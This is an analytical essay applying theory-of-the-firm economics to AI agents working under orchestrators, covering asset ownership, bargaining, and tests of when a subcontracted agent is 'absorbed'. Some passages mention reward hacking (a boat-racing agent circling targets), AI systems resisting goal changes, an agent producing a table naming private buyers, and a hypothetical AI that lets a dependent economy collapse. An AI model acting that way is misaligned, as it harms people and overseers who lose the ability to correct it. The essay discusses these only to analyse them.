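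The tycoon should own the yacht even though he invests nothing in this story, because the chef's skill is worthless without him. Hart and Moore prove that, in general, anyone indispensable to an asset should own it. The company that trains the underlying model could be in the tycoon's position. If no other model can use an agent's notes, then under the theory that company should own the notes as well, which would concentrate control further. The argument fails once several models can use the same notes.

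Hart and Moore also recommend a single owner for assets that are useless apart. If the chef owned the galley and the skipper owned the hull, each could stop the yacht from sailing. If the chef owned both, he and the tycoon would not have to bargain with the skipper. This would not weaken the skipper's reason to invest, since he needed the chef's agreement anyway. In the worked example, too, the outcome is worst when neither company can use the asset alone.

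"Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm" distinguishes owning a firm from buying its services by who can be dismissed. An owner can dismiss one worker and keep the rest, whereas a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. The operator of the van report can end its contract with B's owner, but it would then lose the model, the extraction tools and the records of past tables. If the operator owned all three, it could replace the model and keep the tools and records.

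### What somebody can withdraw from an AI agent

An AI agent depends on several assets, and different companies often hold them.

| Asset | What it gives the agent | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Its general abilities | Whoever holds the only copies; nobody, once the developer has published them |
| Access to a model that another company runs | The same abilities, rented | The company running the model |
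| Accumulated memory | What it has learned from earlier jobs | Whoever controls the storage |
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | Entry to data and systems | Whoever issued them, or the owner of the system they open |
| Accounts on other companies' platforms | Customers, ratings and a history of dealings | The platform |
| Tools | Actions such as searching or making payments | The tool's supplier, or an orchestrator that stops offering the tool |
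| Compute (the processors it runs on) | The ability to run at all | The data centre, or whoever pays the bill |

The power to withdraw an asset matters only to the extent that the asset is hard to replace. An agent stops immediately without compute, but its owner can usually rent processors from someone else by the next day. No one else sells a year of notes about one company's suppliers. Nobody can withdraw the contacts that Helper D carries in her head.

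Holding an asset may also give less control than the theory assumes. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership*, a paper on the economics of property rights, objects that Grossman, Hart and Moore treat residual rights as perfectly enforced. An asset has many valuable features, and it costs money to measure them all and keep others from taking them. B's owner can keep B's weights secret but cannot easily stop the operator from training a substitute on the tables B returns. In the worked example, such a substitute would raise the operator's outside option above zero even though the developer still held the asset.

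Grossman and Hart assume that buying a company reveals nothing a customer couldn't have learned by contracting for an audit. The one exception they allow is that the right to audit may itself be a residual right. That exception could be important for AI agents, because a company running its own model can read the full record of what the model did on each job, while a customer renting an agent usually sees only what the supplier chooses to show.

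### A model that does not invest

Applying any of this to the agents themselves raises a serious difficulty. In both papers, ownership affects the total value only through investments, and Hart and Moore state that the choice of owner is unimportant without them. If *i* and *j* are fixed at 5 and 3 in the example, the two companies produce 52 whoever holds the asset. Only the division changes, with the developer receiving 36 if it holds the asset and 23 if it doesn't.

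The owner of a model with fixed weights pays to adapt it to one orchestrator's work and risks losing that money. The model itself does not invest in its skills to get better terms later. The theory therefore predicts how much developers will spend on specialised agents, and so which agents will exist, but it predicts little about how an existing agent will behave.

Grossman and Hart do allow for something like helper A. They assume that an owner can find many subordinates to carry out a decision, so none can refuse or argue about terms. This assumption simplifies the position of human staff, but it describes fairly exactly a copy that the orchestrator can delete and restart.

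Control can matter even when it doesn't change how much value the parties create. Economists call ownership unimportant in the fixed case because they are measuring that value. But who owns the asset can also affect how many companies are able to refuse a bad instruction.

Learning during deployment weakens the objection. An agent that improves with each job builds up skill that is worth more in one relationship than elsewhere, like a worker who learns on the job, a case Hart and Moore include. It is less clear who is investing. The developer decides whether the agent can learn, and the operator decides which jobs it gets and whether anyone corrects its mistakes. The agent itself would be an investor only if its training had led it to give up some success now for a stronger position later.

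An agent's learning is also easier to take away than a person's. Hart and Moore assume that an investment improves the person who makes it, so the benefit leaves when the person does. An agent's notes are a file, which somebody can keep after dismissing the agent. Hart and Moore warn in a footnote that some of their results may fail when two people build a physical asset together. If one of them will own it outright, the other has no reason to contribute, and joint ownership may be better. Helper C's notes are also a joint product, since its owner supplied the software and the operator a year of jobs. The usual advice to pick a single owner is therefore least reliable for accumulated memory.

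### Rewards as contracts

A developer's instructions to a model have gaps too. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares them in detail with gaps in contracts, starting from the reward function used in training, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such gaps routine and mostly unavoidable. Some arise because a developer decides that thinking further isn't worth the effort. Developers also leave out goals that no known method can train a model to pursue, much as lawyers leave out terms that no court could verify.

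The comparison is weaker on bargaining. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think of machines and designers as negotiating over rewards. They do expect a conflict of interest whenever the reward differs from what the designer wanted, because the system then does well by its own measure at the designer's expense. More tentatively, they suggest that future systems might resist a change of goals. The original reward would then act like the first contract in a renegotiation, and the designer might have to offer the system something to get it to accept a new reward.

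Under property-rights theory, the owner should sell the firm to the worker when the worker's decisions matter most. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield translate this as rewarding a system for the results of the whole business. A program that labels photographs for a social network could be rewarded for the network's size and penalised for bad publicity, as well as scored on its labels. But Hart and Moore distinguish a claim on an asset's profits from control over the asset, and control determines where the firm ends. The photo program would have an owner's incentives but no power to exclude others from using an asset. The proposal also requires the developer to measure everything that matters to the business, which is close to the problem it was meant to solve.

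Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also draw on a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, which separates *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the practical ability to get one's choice carried out. In an ordinary month, the van report's operator has formal authority over which helper does what, but the orchestrator has real authority because only it knows enough to choose. Aghion and Tirole found that subordinates make less effort to gather information when a well-informed boss may overrule them, so a boss can sometimes do better by knowing less. This is awkward for an AI system, because an operator that stays uninformed to get better work also gives up its ability to notice bad work.

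Law and custom can fill some gaps without an owner's decision. If a company hires someone to move boxes across a room and a vase is in the way, she will walk around it even though her contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose future work, or feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think any robust solution will need AI systems to consult outside rules and customs. They wrote before today's language models, which have picked up many of these customs from text and would probably spare the vase. It is harder to know what such a model will do when customs conflict, for example when the boxes contain urgent medical supplies and the vase is sacred.

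### A right to send an agent

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, apply the theory to a person who wants an AI agent to use her existing account on a platform, for example to compare products and place orders. She may do these things by hand, but her contract with the platform often leaves open whether software may do them for her. In practice the platform decides, since it can block the agent. Zhang and Xu model two kinds of case on the disputes between Amazon and Perplexity and between WeChat and Doubao. A shopping agent mainly saves its user time, while an agent in a messaging account also reads what other people have written.

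In Zhang and Xu's model, the user, the agent's provider and the platform each invest before they bargain, then divide the gains by the Shapley value, which gives each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join. If the platform controls delegation, the user and the provider can achieve nothing without its consent. A protected right for the user to delegate lets them achieve something without it, which gives both more reason to invest. But a provider does not bear all the harm its agent might do to the platform or to other people, so it spends too little on safety. Zhang and Xu therefore propose a conditional rule that once an agent has passed a published safety standard, the platform may not refuse it merely for being automated.

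| Who controls delegation | Provider's investment | Value lost compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| User | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| User, if the agent is certified | 1.96 | 9.5% |
| Best possible | 1.89 | 0% |

Zhang and Xu chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any market. In all 14 variants of the model, the provider invested less under platform control than under user control, and certification gave the best result in 13.

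The table supports the property-rights argument less than it seems to. Moving control from the platform to the user changes ownership alone, and it raises the provider's investment by only 7 per cent. The effect is small because the user and the provider achieve much less without the platform, and because what they can achieve without it has a weight of only a sixth in the formula. Most of the improvement comes from the standard, which the provider can meet only by investing 1.96. Zhang and Xu acknowledge that this is more than the provider would choose to invest unaided, so the scheme might need subsidies or reduced liability. The model also combines useful features and safety measures in a single investment, so it is impossible to tell which of them the standard improves.

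Even so, the proposal adds an option between owning an asset and depending on someone who does. The van report's operator has the same power over helper C that the platform has over the shopping agent, because C works with passwords that the orchestrator issued. A contract could let the operator revoke them only for listed reasons, such as a security breach. The operator would still own its databases, and C's owner could adapt C to them with less fear of losing access during a price dispute.

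### Contracts that agents negotiate

Some language models can now negotiate terms for themselves, which bears on the assumption that agents do not bargain. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested six models on a board game, with each model playing against a copy of itself. The players cross a board of sixteen squares, using up a chip of the square's colour with each move. One has red chips and the other blue, so they often need each other's chips. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and otherwise scores nothing.

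In the main version, a player could promise to pay for some of its partner's later moves, but nothing enforced the promise. On average the models failed to pay about 32 per cent of the time, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for the smaller of two Qwen models. Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, a separate model turned the agreement into a short program that transferred the chips automatically. In another, the separate model reread the whole conversation at each turn and decided whether the agreement covered the move.

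Over 80 boards, the players together scored 77 per cent of the maximum without a contract and 89 per cent with a contract in code. On the boards where each player needed two chips from the other, a contract in ordinary language reduced the share of games in which both reached the goal from 61 to 46 per cent, while a contract in code raised it to 79 per cent. The terms were about as generous in both versions, and usually fell a little short of what the players needed. Players with a contract in code made up the difference by trading during the game, but those with one in ordinary language traded less. They cited the contract as a reason for 94 per cent of their refusals, against 74 per cent with code. They seem to have treated an incomplete agreement as complete.

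On half of the boards, only one player could finish alone, so the players had different outside options. With a contract in code, the weaker player's score rose by 68 per cent and the stronger player's did not change significantly, whereas an equal split of the gains, as in the worked example, should have benefited both. The models often agreed to cover the same number of squares for each other and ignored the stronger player's advantage. When they negotiated over final points instead of squares, the terms were much less equal, and a stronger player that made a take-it-or-leave-it offer came out 7.4 points ahead on average. An agent's outside option may therefore affect its terms less predictably than a company's does, and what the agents negotiate over can matter as much as their bargaining position.

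These are small experiments, mostly with one run per board, and the six models were well behind the strongest available in 2026. The game also avoids the hardest part of the theory, because nothing unexpected can happen on a board of sixteen squares and a contract can cover every relevant case. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that precise contracts may do worse where people cannot foresee every outcome, which is when Grossman and Hart expect ownership to matter.

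### Promises without a court

People often rely on each other without ownership or a detailed written contract. Economists call this a *relational contract*, an informal agreement that both sides keep because they value the future relationship. Hadfield and Koh note that these agreements matter inside firms too, partly because they can adapt to events that nobody specified in advance.

Suppose the operator has promised C's owner a fair price whenever the work changes. Breaking the promise would gain the operator 10 once but end goodwill worth 2 a month. If there is a 90 per cent chance each month that the relationship continues, the future goodwill is worth 2 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 18, and the operator keeps its promise. If the chance is 80 per cent, it is worth only 8, and the operator does better by breaking the promise.

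Grossman and Hart doubted that this had much to do with ownership, because a good reputation helps two parties whether or not they belong to the same firm. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy disagreed in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002), arguing that ownership changes how tempting it is to break a promise. The operator's gain of 10 from cheating might depend on having C's notes. If C's owner held them instead, the operator might gain only 5, and it would keep its promise even at 80 per cent. On this view, the parties should choose the owner who makes their informal agreement easiest to keep, even if another party's investment matters more.

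The companies that own agents can still make such agreements, but the agents themselves are badly equipped to do so. Hadfield and Koh point out that informal agreements between people usually depend on payments, while developers typically train agents to pursue narrow goals, such as the number of customers served. Agents would need some form of money or record-keeping to reward each other. Records would help only if an agent could not erase or falsify them. Wyse and colleagues add that an agent that anyone can start and delete at will may have no lasting reputation to protect.

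Software can make promises in one way that people can't. Hadfield and Koh describe research on programs that can read each other's source code before they act. Such a program can be written to cooperate only with partners whose code shows that they will cooperate in return, so two programs can cooperate even if they interact only once. This is harder with a language model, since nobody can yet tell from its weights whether it will cooperate. Its owner can also change its instructions after the other side has inspected them.

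## How to tell whether a subcontracted agent has been absorbed

Promises and contracts protect a subcontracted agent only while it, or its owner, could still walk away. Absorption is the practical loss of that freedom, and the contract and the messages may look the same before and after it. Anyone who wants to know whether it has happened has to examine how the arrangement works. The cost theory and the property-rights theory suggest five questions:

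- Can the orchestrator redirect the agent without agreeing new terms?
- Who holds the agent's memory, credentials and tools?
- Could the agent work for somebody else tomorrow?
- Who bears the gains and losses from its work?
- Can it refuse a job?

For software, "it" usually has to mean the agent together with its owner.

Records can help show whether the agent's owner still bargains over changes to the work. If the orchestrator changed the layout of its tables twelve times last year and never paid extra, either the changes were trivial or the owner had stopped bargaining over them. An experiment can help show whether the agent could work elsewhere. Suppose an agent with a year of notes gets 90 per cent of its present customer's tables right, while a copy without the notes gets 70 per cent. If both get 70 per cent right for a new customer, the notes add 20 percentage points of accuracy for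 the present customer but don't help with the new one.

Refusal is harder to observe, because an agent that has never refused may never have received a job it objected to. Better evidence comes from what happened after a past refusal, or from sending a test job that breaks the owner's published terms. The answers about refusal and exit matter most, because they define absorption. The other answers mainly help explain why an agent has lost the ability to refuse or leave, or predict that it soon will.

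### Why the answers tend to move together

In the 1980s Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied how electronics manufacturers organised their sales forces. Some salespeople were employees on fixed wages who could not sell other manufacturers' products. Others were independent representatives who were paid only on commission and could sell for several manufacturers. Manufacturers were more likely to use employees when performance was hard to evaluate, or when they needed salespeople to do things other than sell, such as cooperate with colleagues.

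Holmstrom and Milgrom (1994) argue in *The Firm as an Incentive System* that these two packages arise because strong financial incentives, worker ownership of assets and freedom from direct control are complements, meaning that each works better when the others are present. If so, a job that has one should usually have all three.

Most workers have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Holmström argues in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), that a high commission on the measurable task draws attention away from the rest. If the van report's operator pays for each table, for example, the owner of an extraction agent has little reason to make it stop and warn that a dealer's prices look wrong. Paying less per table reduces this problem, but it also makes the customer's work less attractive than the worker's other activities. An employer can respond by restricting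 those activities.

In an invented example, a worker has ten hours to divide between her employer's job and outside work. After she has spent *t* hours on the job, another hour there is worth 12 − *t* dollars, while an hour of outside work is always worth 4 dollars to her. The most valuable division is eight hours on the job and two outside, worth 72 dollars in total. She chooses this division if she keeps everything the job produces. If she keeps only half, she stops after four hours, when her half of the next hour's value has dropped to 4 dollars. A ban on outside work makes her spend all ten hours on the job.

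| Share of the job's value that the worker keeps | Total value if she may work outside | Total value if she may not |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72 | 70 |
| Two-thirds | 70 | 70 |
| Half | 64 | 70 |

The ban wastes 2 dollars when her pay is high and saves 6 when it is low. An employer might still choose low pay because the job is hard to measure, and a large commission based on a poor measure would make her income depend heavily on luck. Difficulty of measurement therefore leads to weak incentives, and weak incentives lead to less freedom. Ownership also matters because some of a salesperson's work brings in sales only later. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the independent representative owns those future returns and the employee doesn't, so the manufacturer pays the employee a wage and directs her time as it likes. Holmström notes that the manufacturer loses some of the employee's initiative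 in exchange.

This argument is weaker for software. An owner can start another copy of an extraction agent for the next customer, so work for one customer need not take attention from another. The answers should therefore agree less reliably for AI agents than for sales staff. Dependence on one customer still makes them more likely to agree. An agent whose notes are useful to only one customer will find less work elsewhere, so its owner is less able to ask for new terms or to refuse.

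Holmstrom (1999), in *The Firm As A Subeconomy*, gives a further reason to look at assets. He compares the firm to a small island economy where whoever owns the assets can write the rules for everyone who wants to use them, though the right to leave limits how badly the owner can treat people. An orchestrator that issues the passwords for forty agents can impose the same conditions on all of them without negotiating with any.

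### The grocer objection

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972) that an employer has no more authority over a worker than a customer has over a grocer. Hart explains their argument in *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm* (1989) by considering a worker who ignores an instruction. The employer is unlikely to sue, and the worst the worker can expect is dismissal. A customer who dislikes the vegetables can likewise "dismiss" the grocer by shopping somewhere else. If they are right, an orchestrator that stops using an agent has only changed suppliers, and calling an agent "absorbed" means only that the commercial relationship is a long one.

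Alchian and Demsetz instead explained firms by the difficulty of measuring each person's contribution to joint work. When two men lift cargo into a truck together, nobody can tell from the loaded truck how much each lifted, so both are tempted to slack. Somebody should watch them, and the watcher will do this properly if she keeps whatever remains after paying the others. Hart replies that this doesn't show why the watcher and the workers have to belong to one firm, since independent companies also hire auditors.

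One answer to the grocer objection is that American law gives employees duties of loyalty and obedience that independent contractors do not owe each other, as Hart mentions in a footnote. This is little help with software, which has no legal duties. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) find that computer scientists' concept of an agent also lacks duties of loyalty, and propose that developers incorporate them into model training.

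Herbert Simon had given a better answer two decades before Alchian and Demsetz. In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), he formalized an idea close to Coase's, that the two sides agree on a wage first and the employer chooses the task later, within an agreed range.

Suppose an employer will want either a price table or a battery table next month, with equal chances. The one it wants will be worth 10 and the other 2. The price table costs the worker 3 in effort and the battery table 4. A contract signed now for the price table is worth 6 on average and costs 3, so together they gain 3. If the employer instead pays a wage and chooses later, it always gets the table worth 10, at an average cost of 3.5, and they gain 6.5. If the battery table cost the worker 13, choosing later would gain them only 2, less than the 3 from the fixed contract. The worker should then insist on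 excluding the battery table from the tasks the employer can choose from. Simon's employment contract therefore suits cases where the employer cares a great deal which task gets done and the worker cares very little.

This explains why both sides might want such an agreement, and it supports using redirection without new terms as a sign of absorption. It doesn't completely answer Alchian and Demsetz, because Simon leaves out the option of waiting until the need is known and then agreeing a price, as a customer does at the grocer's. And if the worker breaks her agreement to obey, the employer's usual remedy is still dismissal.

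Hart's answer rests on a point he also made with Moore, that an employer who dismisses a worker keeps the assets and can give them to the next one. A customer who leaves a grocer takes away only her own business, which matters little to a grocer with hundreds of other customers. The employer and the customer are both free to end the relationship, but the worker loses far more than the grocer when it ends, so she has more reason to do as she is told. The difference is one of degree, so a grocer who sold everything to one household, from a shop that only that household could unlock, would be about as obedient as an employee.

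Software differs from both the grocer and the employee because an orchestrator may be able to do more than end the relationship. It may be able to rewrite a copy's instructions in the middle of a job, delete its notes, or withdraw a single permission. Desai and Riedl point out that a program can also make an action unavailable through its API, the defined channel through which other programs make requests of it. They consider this kind of limit arguably stronger than the legal discipline that applies to a human agent. Alchian and Demsetz's objection therefore works well for an agent that runs on its owner's computers and serves many customers, but not for one whose instructions the orchestrator can change at will.

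### Tests in accounting and competition law

Accountants and competition authorities already have to decide when legally separate companies are really one. The international accounting standard IFRS 10 determines which companies a parent must include in its consolidated accounts, the accounts that present a whole group as a single business. A parent controls another company when three conditions hold:

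- It has *power*, meaning existing rights that let it direct the activities that most affect the company's returns.
- It is exposed to *variable returns*, so it gains or loses depending on how the company performs.
- It can use its power to affect those returns.

An investor can have power without holding a majority of the votes. In one of the standard's examples, an investor holds 48 per cent of the votes, and the rest belong to thousands of shareholders who each hold no more than 1 per cent and have no arrangement to act together. The investor has power because the others are too scattered to outvote it. Rights that only protect their holder in unusual circumstances, such as a lender's right to seize property after a default, do not count as power.

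The standard is much stricter about dependence than the absorption questions are. A supplier that relies on its main customer is not under that customer's control unless the customer also has other rights. Helper C is in roughly this position, and its owner also keeps the profit or loss on its work, so the operator would struggle to meet the condition on variable returns. An accountant would probably leave C's owner out of the operator's accounts. That would be sensible for investors, who want to know who owes which debts, but they couldn't learn from it whether C could turn down a job.

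Competition law comes closer to the question of refusal. Cartel rules forbid certain agreements between independent businesses, so courts have to decide whether a parent and its subsidiary count as independent. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), a steel company and its wholly owned subsidiary had tried to keep a new competitor out of the market. The US Supreme Court held that the two could not conspire with each other under the Sherman Act because they had a complete unity of interest. In *Viho v. Commission* (1996), a Dutch wholesaler complained that the pen maker Parker had forbidden its subsidiaries to sell outside their national territories. The European Court of Justice found no agreement between separate businesses, since the subsidiaries had no real autonomy and followed their parent's instructions.

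The absorption questions are meant to measure something close to "real autonomy". But both parents owned all of their subsidiaries' shares, so neither decision settles the case of an agent that depends on its customer but belongs to someone else. Courts also have reason to be cautious about extending the idea, because an agreement inside a single economic unit escapes the cartel rules, since a company cannot conspire with itself. If dependence alone were enough to create such a unit, a company whose orchestrator had made five competing suppliers dependent on it could set prices for all five and claim that they were one business.

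In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the US Supreme Court looked past legal form in the opposite direction. The league's teams licensed their logos through a jointly owned company and argued that they were a single business when they did so. The court disagreed because each team owned its own trademarks and pursued its own interests, so their joint decisions brought together independent centres of decision-making. Ownership of the asset mattered, as it did with Grossman and Hart's client list.

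### Verdicts on helpers A, B and C

| Question | Helper A (fresh copies) | Helper B (rented, many customers) | Helper C (rented, a year of notes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the orchestrator redirect it without new terms? | Yes, at any moment | It can choose the tables but not how B works | On paper, as with B; in practice its owner can hardly object |
| Who holds its memory, credentials and tools? | The orchestrator; no memory survives the job | B's owner | Its owner has the software, the orchestrator issued the passwords, and the contract doesn't settle who keeps the notes |
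| Could it work for someone else tomorrow? | No | Yes, and it already does | Only without its passwords, and its notes would be of little use |
| Who bears the gains and losses? | The operator | B's owner | C's owner |
| Can it refuse? | Only where its training makes it refuse | Yes | Yes, at the risk of nearly all its business |
| Verdict | Inside from the start | Separate | Absorbed |

Strictly speaking, the orchestrator has not absorbed A, because A was never a separate party. A copy may still decline some jobs, but its refusals come from the developer's training, and every copy will tend to refuse in the same cases. B is separate on every question, even though the orchestrator decides what B works on.

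C is harder to classify because its contract is the same as B's was and its owner still takes the profit. C differs from B in how much its owner risks by refusing a job. Suppose B's owner earns $500 a month from the operator and would need a month to find a replacement customer. Refusing a job then risks at most $500. C's owner earns $900 a month from the operator and the customers who found C through the orchestrator, and would need eight months to build up the same income elsewhere, so it risks $7,200.

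The orchestrator now requests a table that names individual van buyers, which breaks both owners' terms of use and has an expected legal cost of $2,000. B's owner is better off refusing. C's owner is better off producing the table and hoping that nobody complains. C's owner would also have refused a year earlier, when it had no notes and no customers obtained through the orchestrator. It still has the right to withdraw C at a month's notice, but using that right has become too expensive.

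The orchestrator has absorbed C, but not necessarily the company that owns it. The company still has the software and can start a fresh copy for a new customer on the same terms as B. If it has ten other products, losing C would be a nuisance, and it might refuse the orchestrator on principle. If C is its only product, the company is in much the same position as C. Employment lawyers face a similar problem with people who are self-employed on paper but depend on one client.

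C's pay fits badly with the rest of its position. Its owner bears the risk of an independent business without the freedom that normally goes with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory implies that this combination should be rare among sales staff. It may be more common among software agents, because it can arise without anyone deciding on it. Notes and referrals accumulate with each job, while the contract stays the same unless someone changes it, so the orchestrator may have absorbed C gradually rather than on a particular day.

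Absorption of this kind can also be reversed without changing the notes. If C's owner found half of its customers independently, and the operator could cancel C's passwords only for listed reasons, a refusal would put much less at risk.

### Control by the orchestrator and control by its operator

The table treats the passwords as the orchestrator's, although any legal right to them belongs to its operator. The legal definition of agency that Desai and Riedl quote describes a relationship between *persons*, in which one agrees to act for another and under the other's control. An orchestrator is software, so it cannot be C's principal (the party for whom an agent acts). Its promises bind the company behind it, if they bind anyone. When Air Canada's customer-service chatbot promised a passenger a price the airline did not want to offer, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

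Hart lists the five rights that Alchian and Demsetz gave to the owner of a firm: to keep what is left after everyone else has been paid, to observe the members' work, to be the party common to all the contracts, to change who belongs to the team, and to sell these rights. In the van report, these rights are split between the orchestrator and the operator. The orchestrator observes the work, deals with every helper and can replace any of them, while the operator keeps the profit and could sell the business. In Alchian and Demsetz's firm, one person has all five rights because the profit gives that person a reason to watch carefully. An orchestrator with no share in the profit has a reason to watch carefully only if its training gave it one.

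One can test whether the operator or the orchestrator has absorbed C by imagining that the operator replaces the orchestrator with a different model. If C's notes and passwords would work equally well under the replacement, C belongs to the operator's organisation, and the orchestrator was only managing it. Similarly, under IFRS 10, a fund manager who makes every decision does not control the fund if a single investor can dismiss her without giving a reason, because she is then acting on that investor's behalf.

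The standard also requires that the investor be able to use this right in practice, and it lists obstacles that can prevent this, including the absence of any other manager able to do the job. An orchestrator could create such an obstacle without intending to. Suppose it has hired forty agents over two years to help produce a monthly report, and it keeps the only record of which password opens which database. The operator can still switch the orchestrator off, but its staff would need three months to reconstruct that record, and the operator would miss three reports. Control over the agents has then partly moved to the orchestrator, although the operator keeps every legal right.

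### Work in one place and accountability in another

The party that directs the work may not be the one accountable for it. *Redrawing the AI Map* separates the *interface boundary*, where users make requests and a system routes the work, from the *accountability boundary*, where responsibility, evidence, review and approval lie. An orchestrator can move the first without moving the second.

*Going Headless?* argues that accountability tends to stay with the company that delegates the work when results are hard to verify or responsibility can't be transferred. These conditions are separate. A lawyer, for example, remains responsible for a brief she files even if another company's software found the citations and someone has checked them all. Insurance, certification and warranties can make responsibility easier to transfer. Without them, a company may hand over almost all the work and remain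 as liable as before.

Accountability is therefore an unreliable sign of absorption. C's owner may still be liable for errors in C's tables after losing practical control over how C makes them. The owner may also be unable to defend itself if the orchestrator keeps the logs that prove an instruction was ambiguous. According to *Redrawing the AI Map*, an orchestrator can take a different path each time it runs, so a useful record has to include the tools it called, the choices it made and the finished table.

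The paper also predicts that as verification gets cheaper, companies will hand over the work before they hand over responsibility for it. After a serious failure, it expects them to take back evidence, review and approval first, and they may go on using outside agents for the work itself. The paper illustrates the first prediction with automated investment advice in the United States, where algorithms took over much of the work within firms that remained registered and regulated as advisers. Both predictions are theoretical, and the paper does not test them on data.

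### Edges defined by control or by information

Biologists and AI researchers have proposed other ways to find where an agent ends. The biologist Michael Levin, in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), defines a self by the events that a system can measure, model and try to affect. For a bacterium, these events are all close by in space and time, while a person may plan for grandchildren who do not exist yet. Levin focuses mainly on how cells combine. Cells that share signals through gap junctions, channels that directly connect their interiors, can pursue goals that no single cell could, such as building an organ. He describes cancer as the reverse, in which a cell loses its connection and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings.

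This fits helper A, the copy, which freely exchanges drafts and instructions with the orchestrator. It is less useful for distinguishing B from C. The orchestrator measures the quality of B's tables, predicts how B will respond to a request and tries to influence the result, just as it does with C. Careful customers do the same with any important supplier, so a definition based only on what a system models and tries to affect would count many suppliers as part of their customers.

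Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, proposes a more exact definition. It starts from a Markov blanket, as active inference does, and divides the world into the system's interior *V*, an active boundary *A* through which it acts, a passive boundary *P* through which it perceives, and the environment *E*. Critch then measures how well the boundary separates inside from outside. *Infiltration* is the information that enters without passing through perception. For one time step, this can be written as

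I(*V*′, *A*′ ; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*)

where the primes mark the next moment. It measures how much the environment reveals about the system's next state and action, to someone who already knows its present state, its present action and what it perceives. If the answer is zero, nothing has bypassed the boundary.

If the orchestrator sends C the message "use list prices", the instruction arrives through *P*, and infiltration is zero. If the orchestrator writes the same instruction directly into C's notes, it bypasses C's perception. If it chooses between two settings by tossing a coin and writes the result into the notes, infiltration is exactly one bit, because nothing C could perceive would have predicted the setting. Critch's measure therefore detects control that would not appear in the contract or the messages. *Exfiltration* correspondingly measures information that leaves the interior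 without passing through the system's actions, as when the orchestrator reads C's private notes.

*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), a survey of posts on the idea, offers a simpler version. It describes an agent's boundary by what only that agent can observe and control, and compares these to permissions to read and write a file. This makes the question about assets more precise, because C's owner may hold the notes and still have little privacy or control if the orchestrator can read and change every line.

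Critch's account also allows for consent. When two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, Critch does not count this as a violation if each opens in accordance with its own *decision rule*, which describes how it responds to what it perceives. But an agent whose rule is to accept everything easily meets this condition. If C's owner has configured it never to turn down a request from its main customer, every such request is consistent with C's decision rule, including the one for buyers' names.

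Dependence can also grow while every boundary stays intact. A reader's comment on the compilation describes an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining it. People die because they have no alternative, although the AI has not interfered with anyone's body or mind. Another reader replied that the AI might have broken a promise, but there may have been no promise. An economist would say these people have lost their outside option. C lost its outside option too, and neither Levin's definition nor Critch's measures of information flow detect this loss directly. Critch does require the environment to stay hospitable enough for a system to survive, but an agent doing well under one customer can meet this condition even if it has no other customer to turn to.

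The theory of the firm has its own weakness here, because it assumes that the parties have separate interests. An outside option matters to a supplier that would sometimes like to use it, but a fresh copy of the orchestrator may have no aim that the orchestrator lacks, so it may make little sense to ask whether the copy could leave. Critch discusses *functional decision theory*, a theory of rational choice in which an agent treats everything that runs its function as itself. By that standard, all the copies in helper A are one agent. He points out that this leaves open how two nearly identical programs would recognise, or decide, that they are the same.

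The problem extends beyond copies that the orchestrator starts itself. B could run on the same underlying model as the orchestrator, since many companies rent models from the same few developers. B would still have its own customers and an owner who could afford to refuse, so it would count as independent on every absorption question. But its judgement might add little to the orchestrator's. Suppose each would recognise 80 per cent of harmful instructions. If their mistakes are independent, 4 per cent of harmful instructions would get past both. If they always make the same mistakes, 20 per cent would, and B's freedom to refuse would give no extra protection unless its owner is also paying attention.

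## People who work under an AI's direction

A human helper who is free to refuse may catch mistakes that an agent like B would repeat, because her judgement doesn't come from the orchestrator's model. She also takes her skill with her when she leaves. An operator cannot start a second copy of her, although a model may learn part of what she knows from records of her work.

Nobody can own another person's skill, so in Hart and Moore's theory an employer's power over a worker depends on the assets she needs and the alternatives she has. Helper D, the freelance analyst who writes the van report's forecast chapter, needs her contacts in the trade. Suppose her chapter is worth $3,000 a month to the operator. She could earn *a* elsewhere, and the operator could net *b* by using someone else. If they split the gain from working together equally, her fee is *a* + (3,000 − *a* − *b*) ÷ 2. She would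 lose the second term each month if she left.

| Who holds the contacts | *a* | *b* | Her fee | Her loss if she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D herself | $2,000 | $0 | $2,500 | $500 |
| The operator, in a database only D knows how to use | $400 | $0 | $1,700 | $1,300 |
| The operator, in a database another analyst could use | $400 | $1,000 | $1,200 | $800 |

D is equally skilled in all three cases. When the operator holds the contacts, other publishers will pay her much less, so her fee falls and leaving costs her more than twice as much. If another analyst could use the database, her fee falls again. Leaving then costs her fewer dollars than in the second case, but only because she earns less, and she would still lose two-thirds of her income.

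### Uber and its drivers

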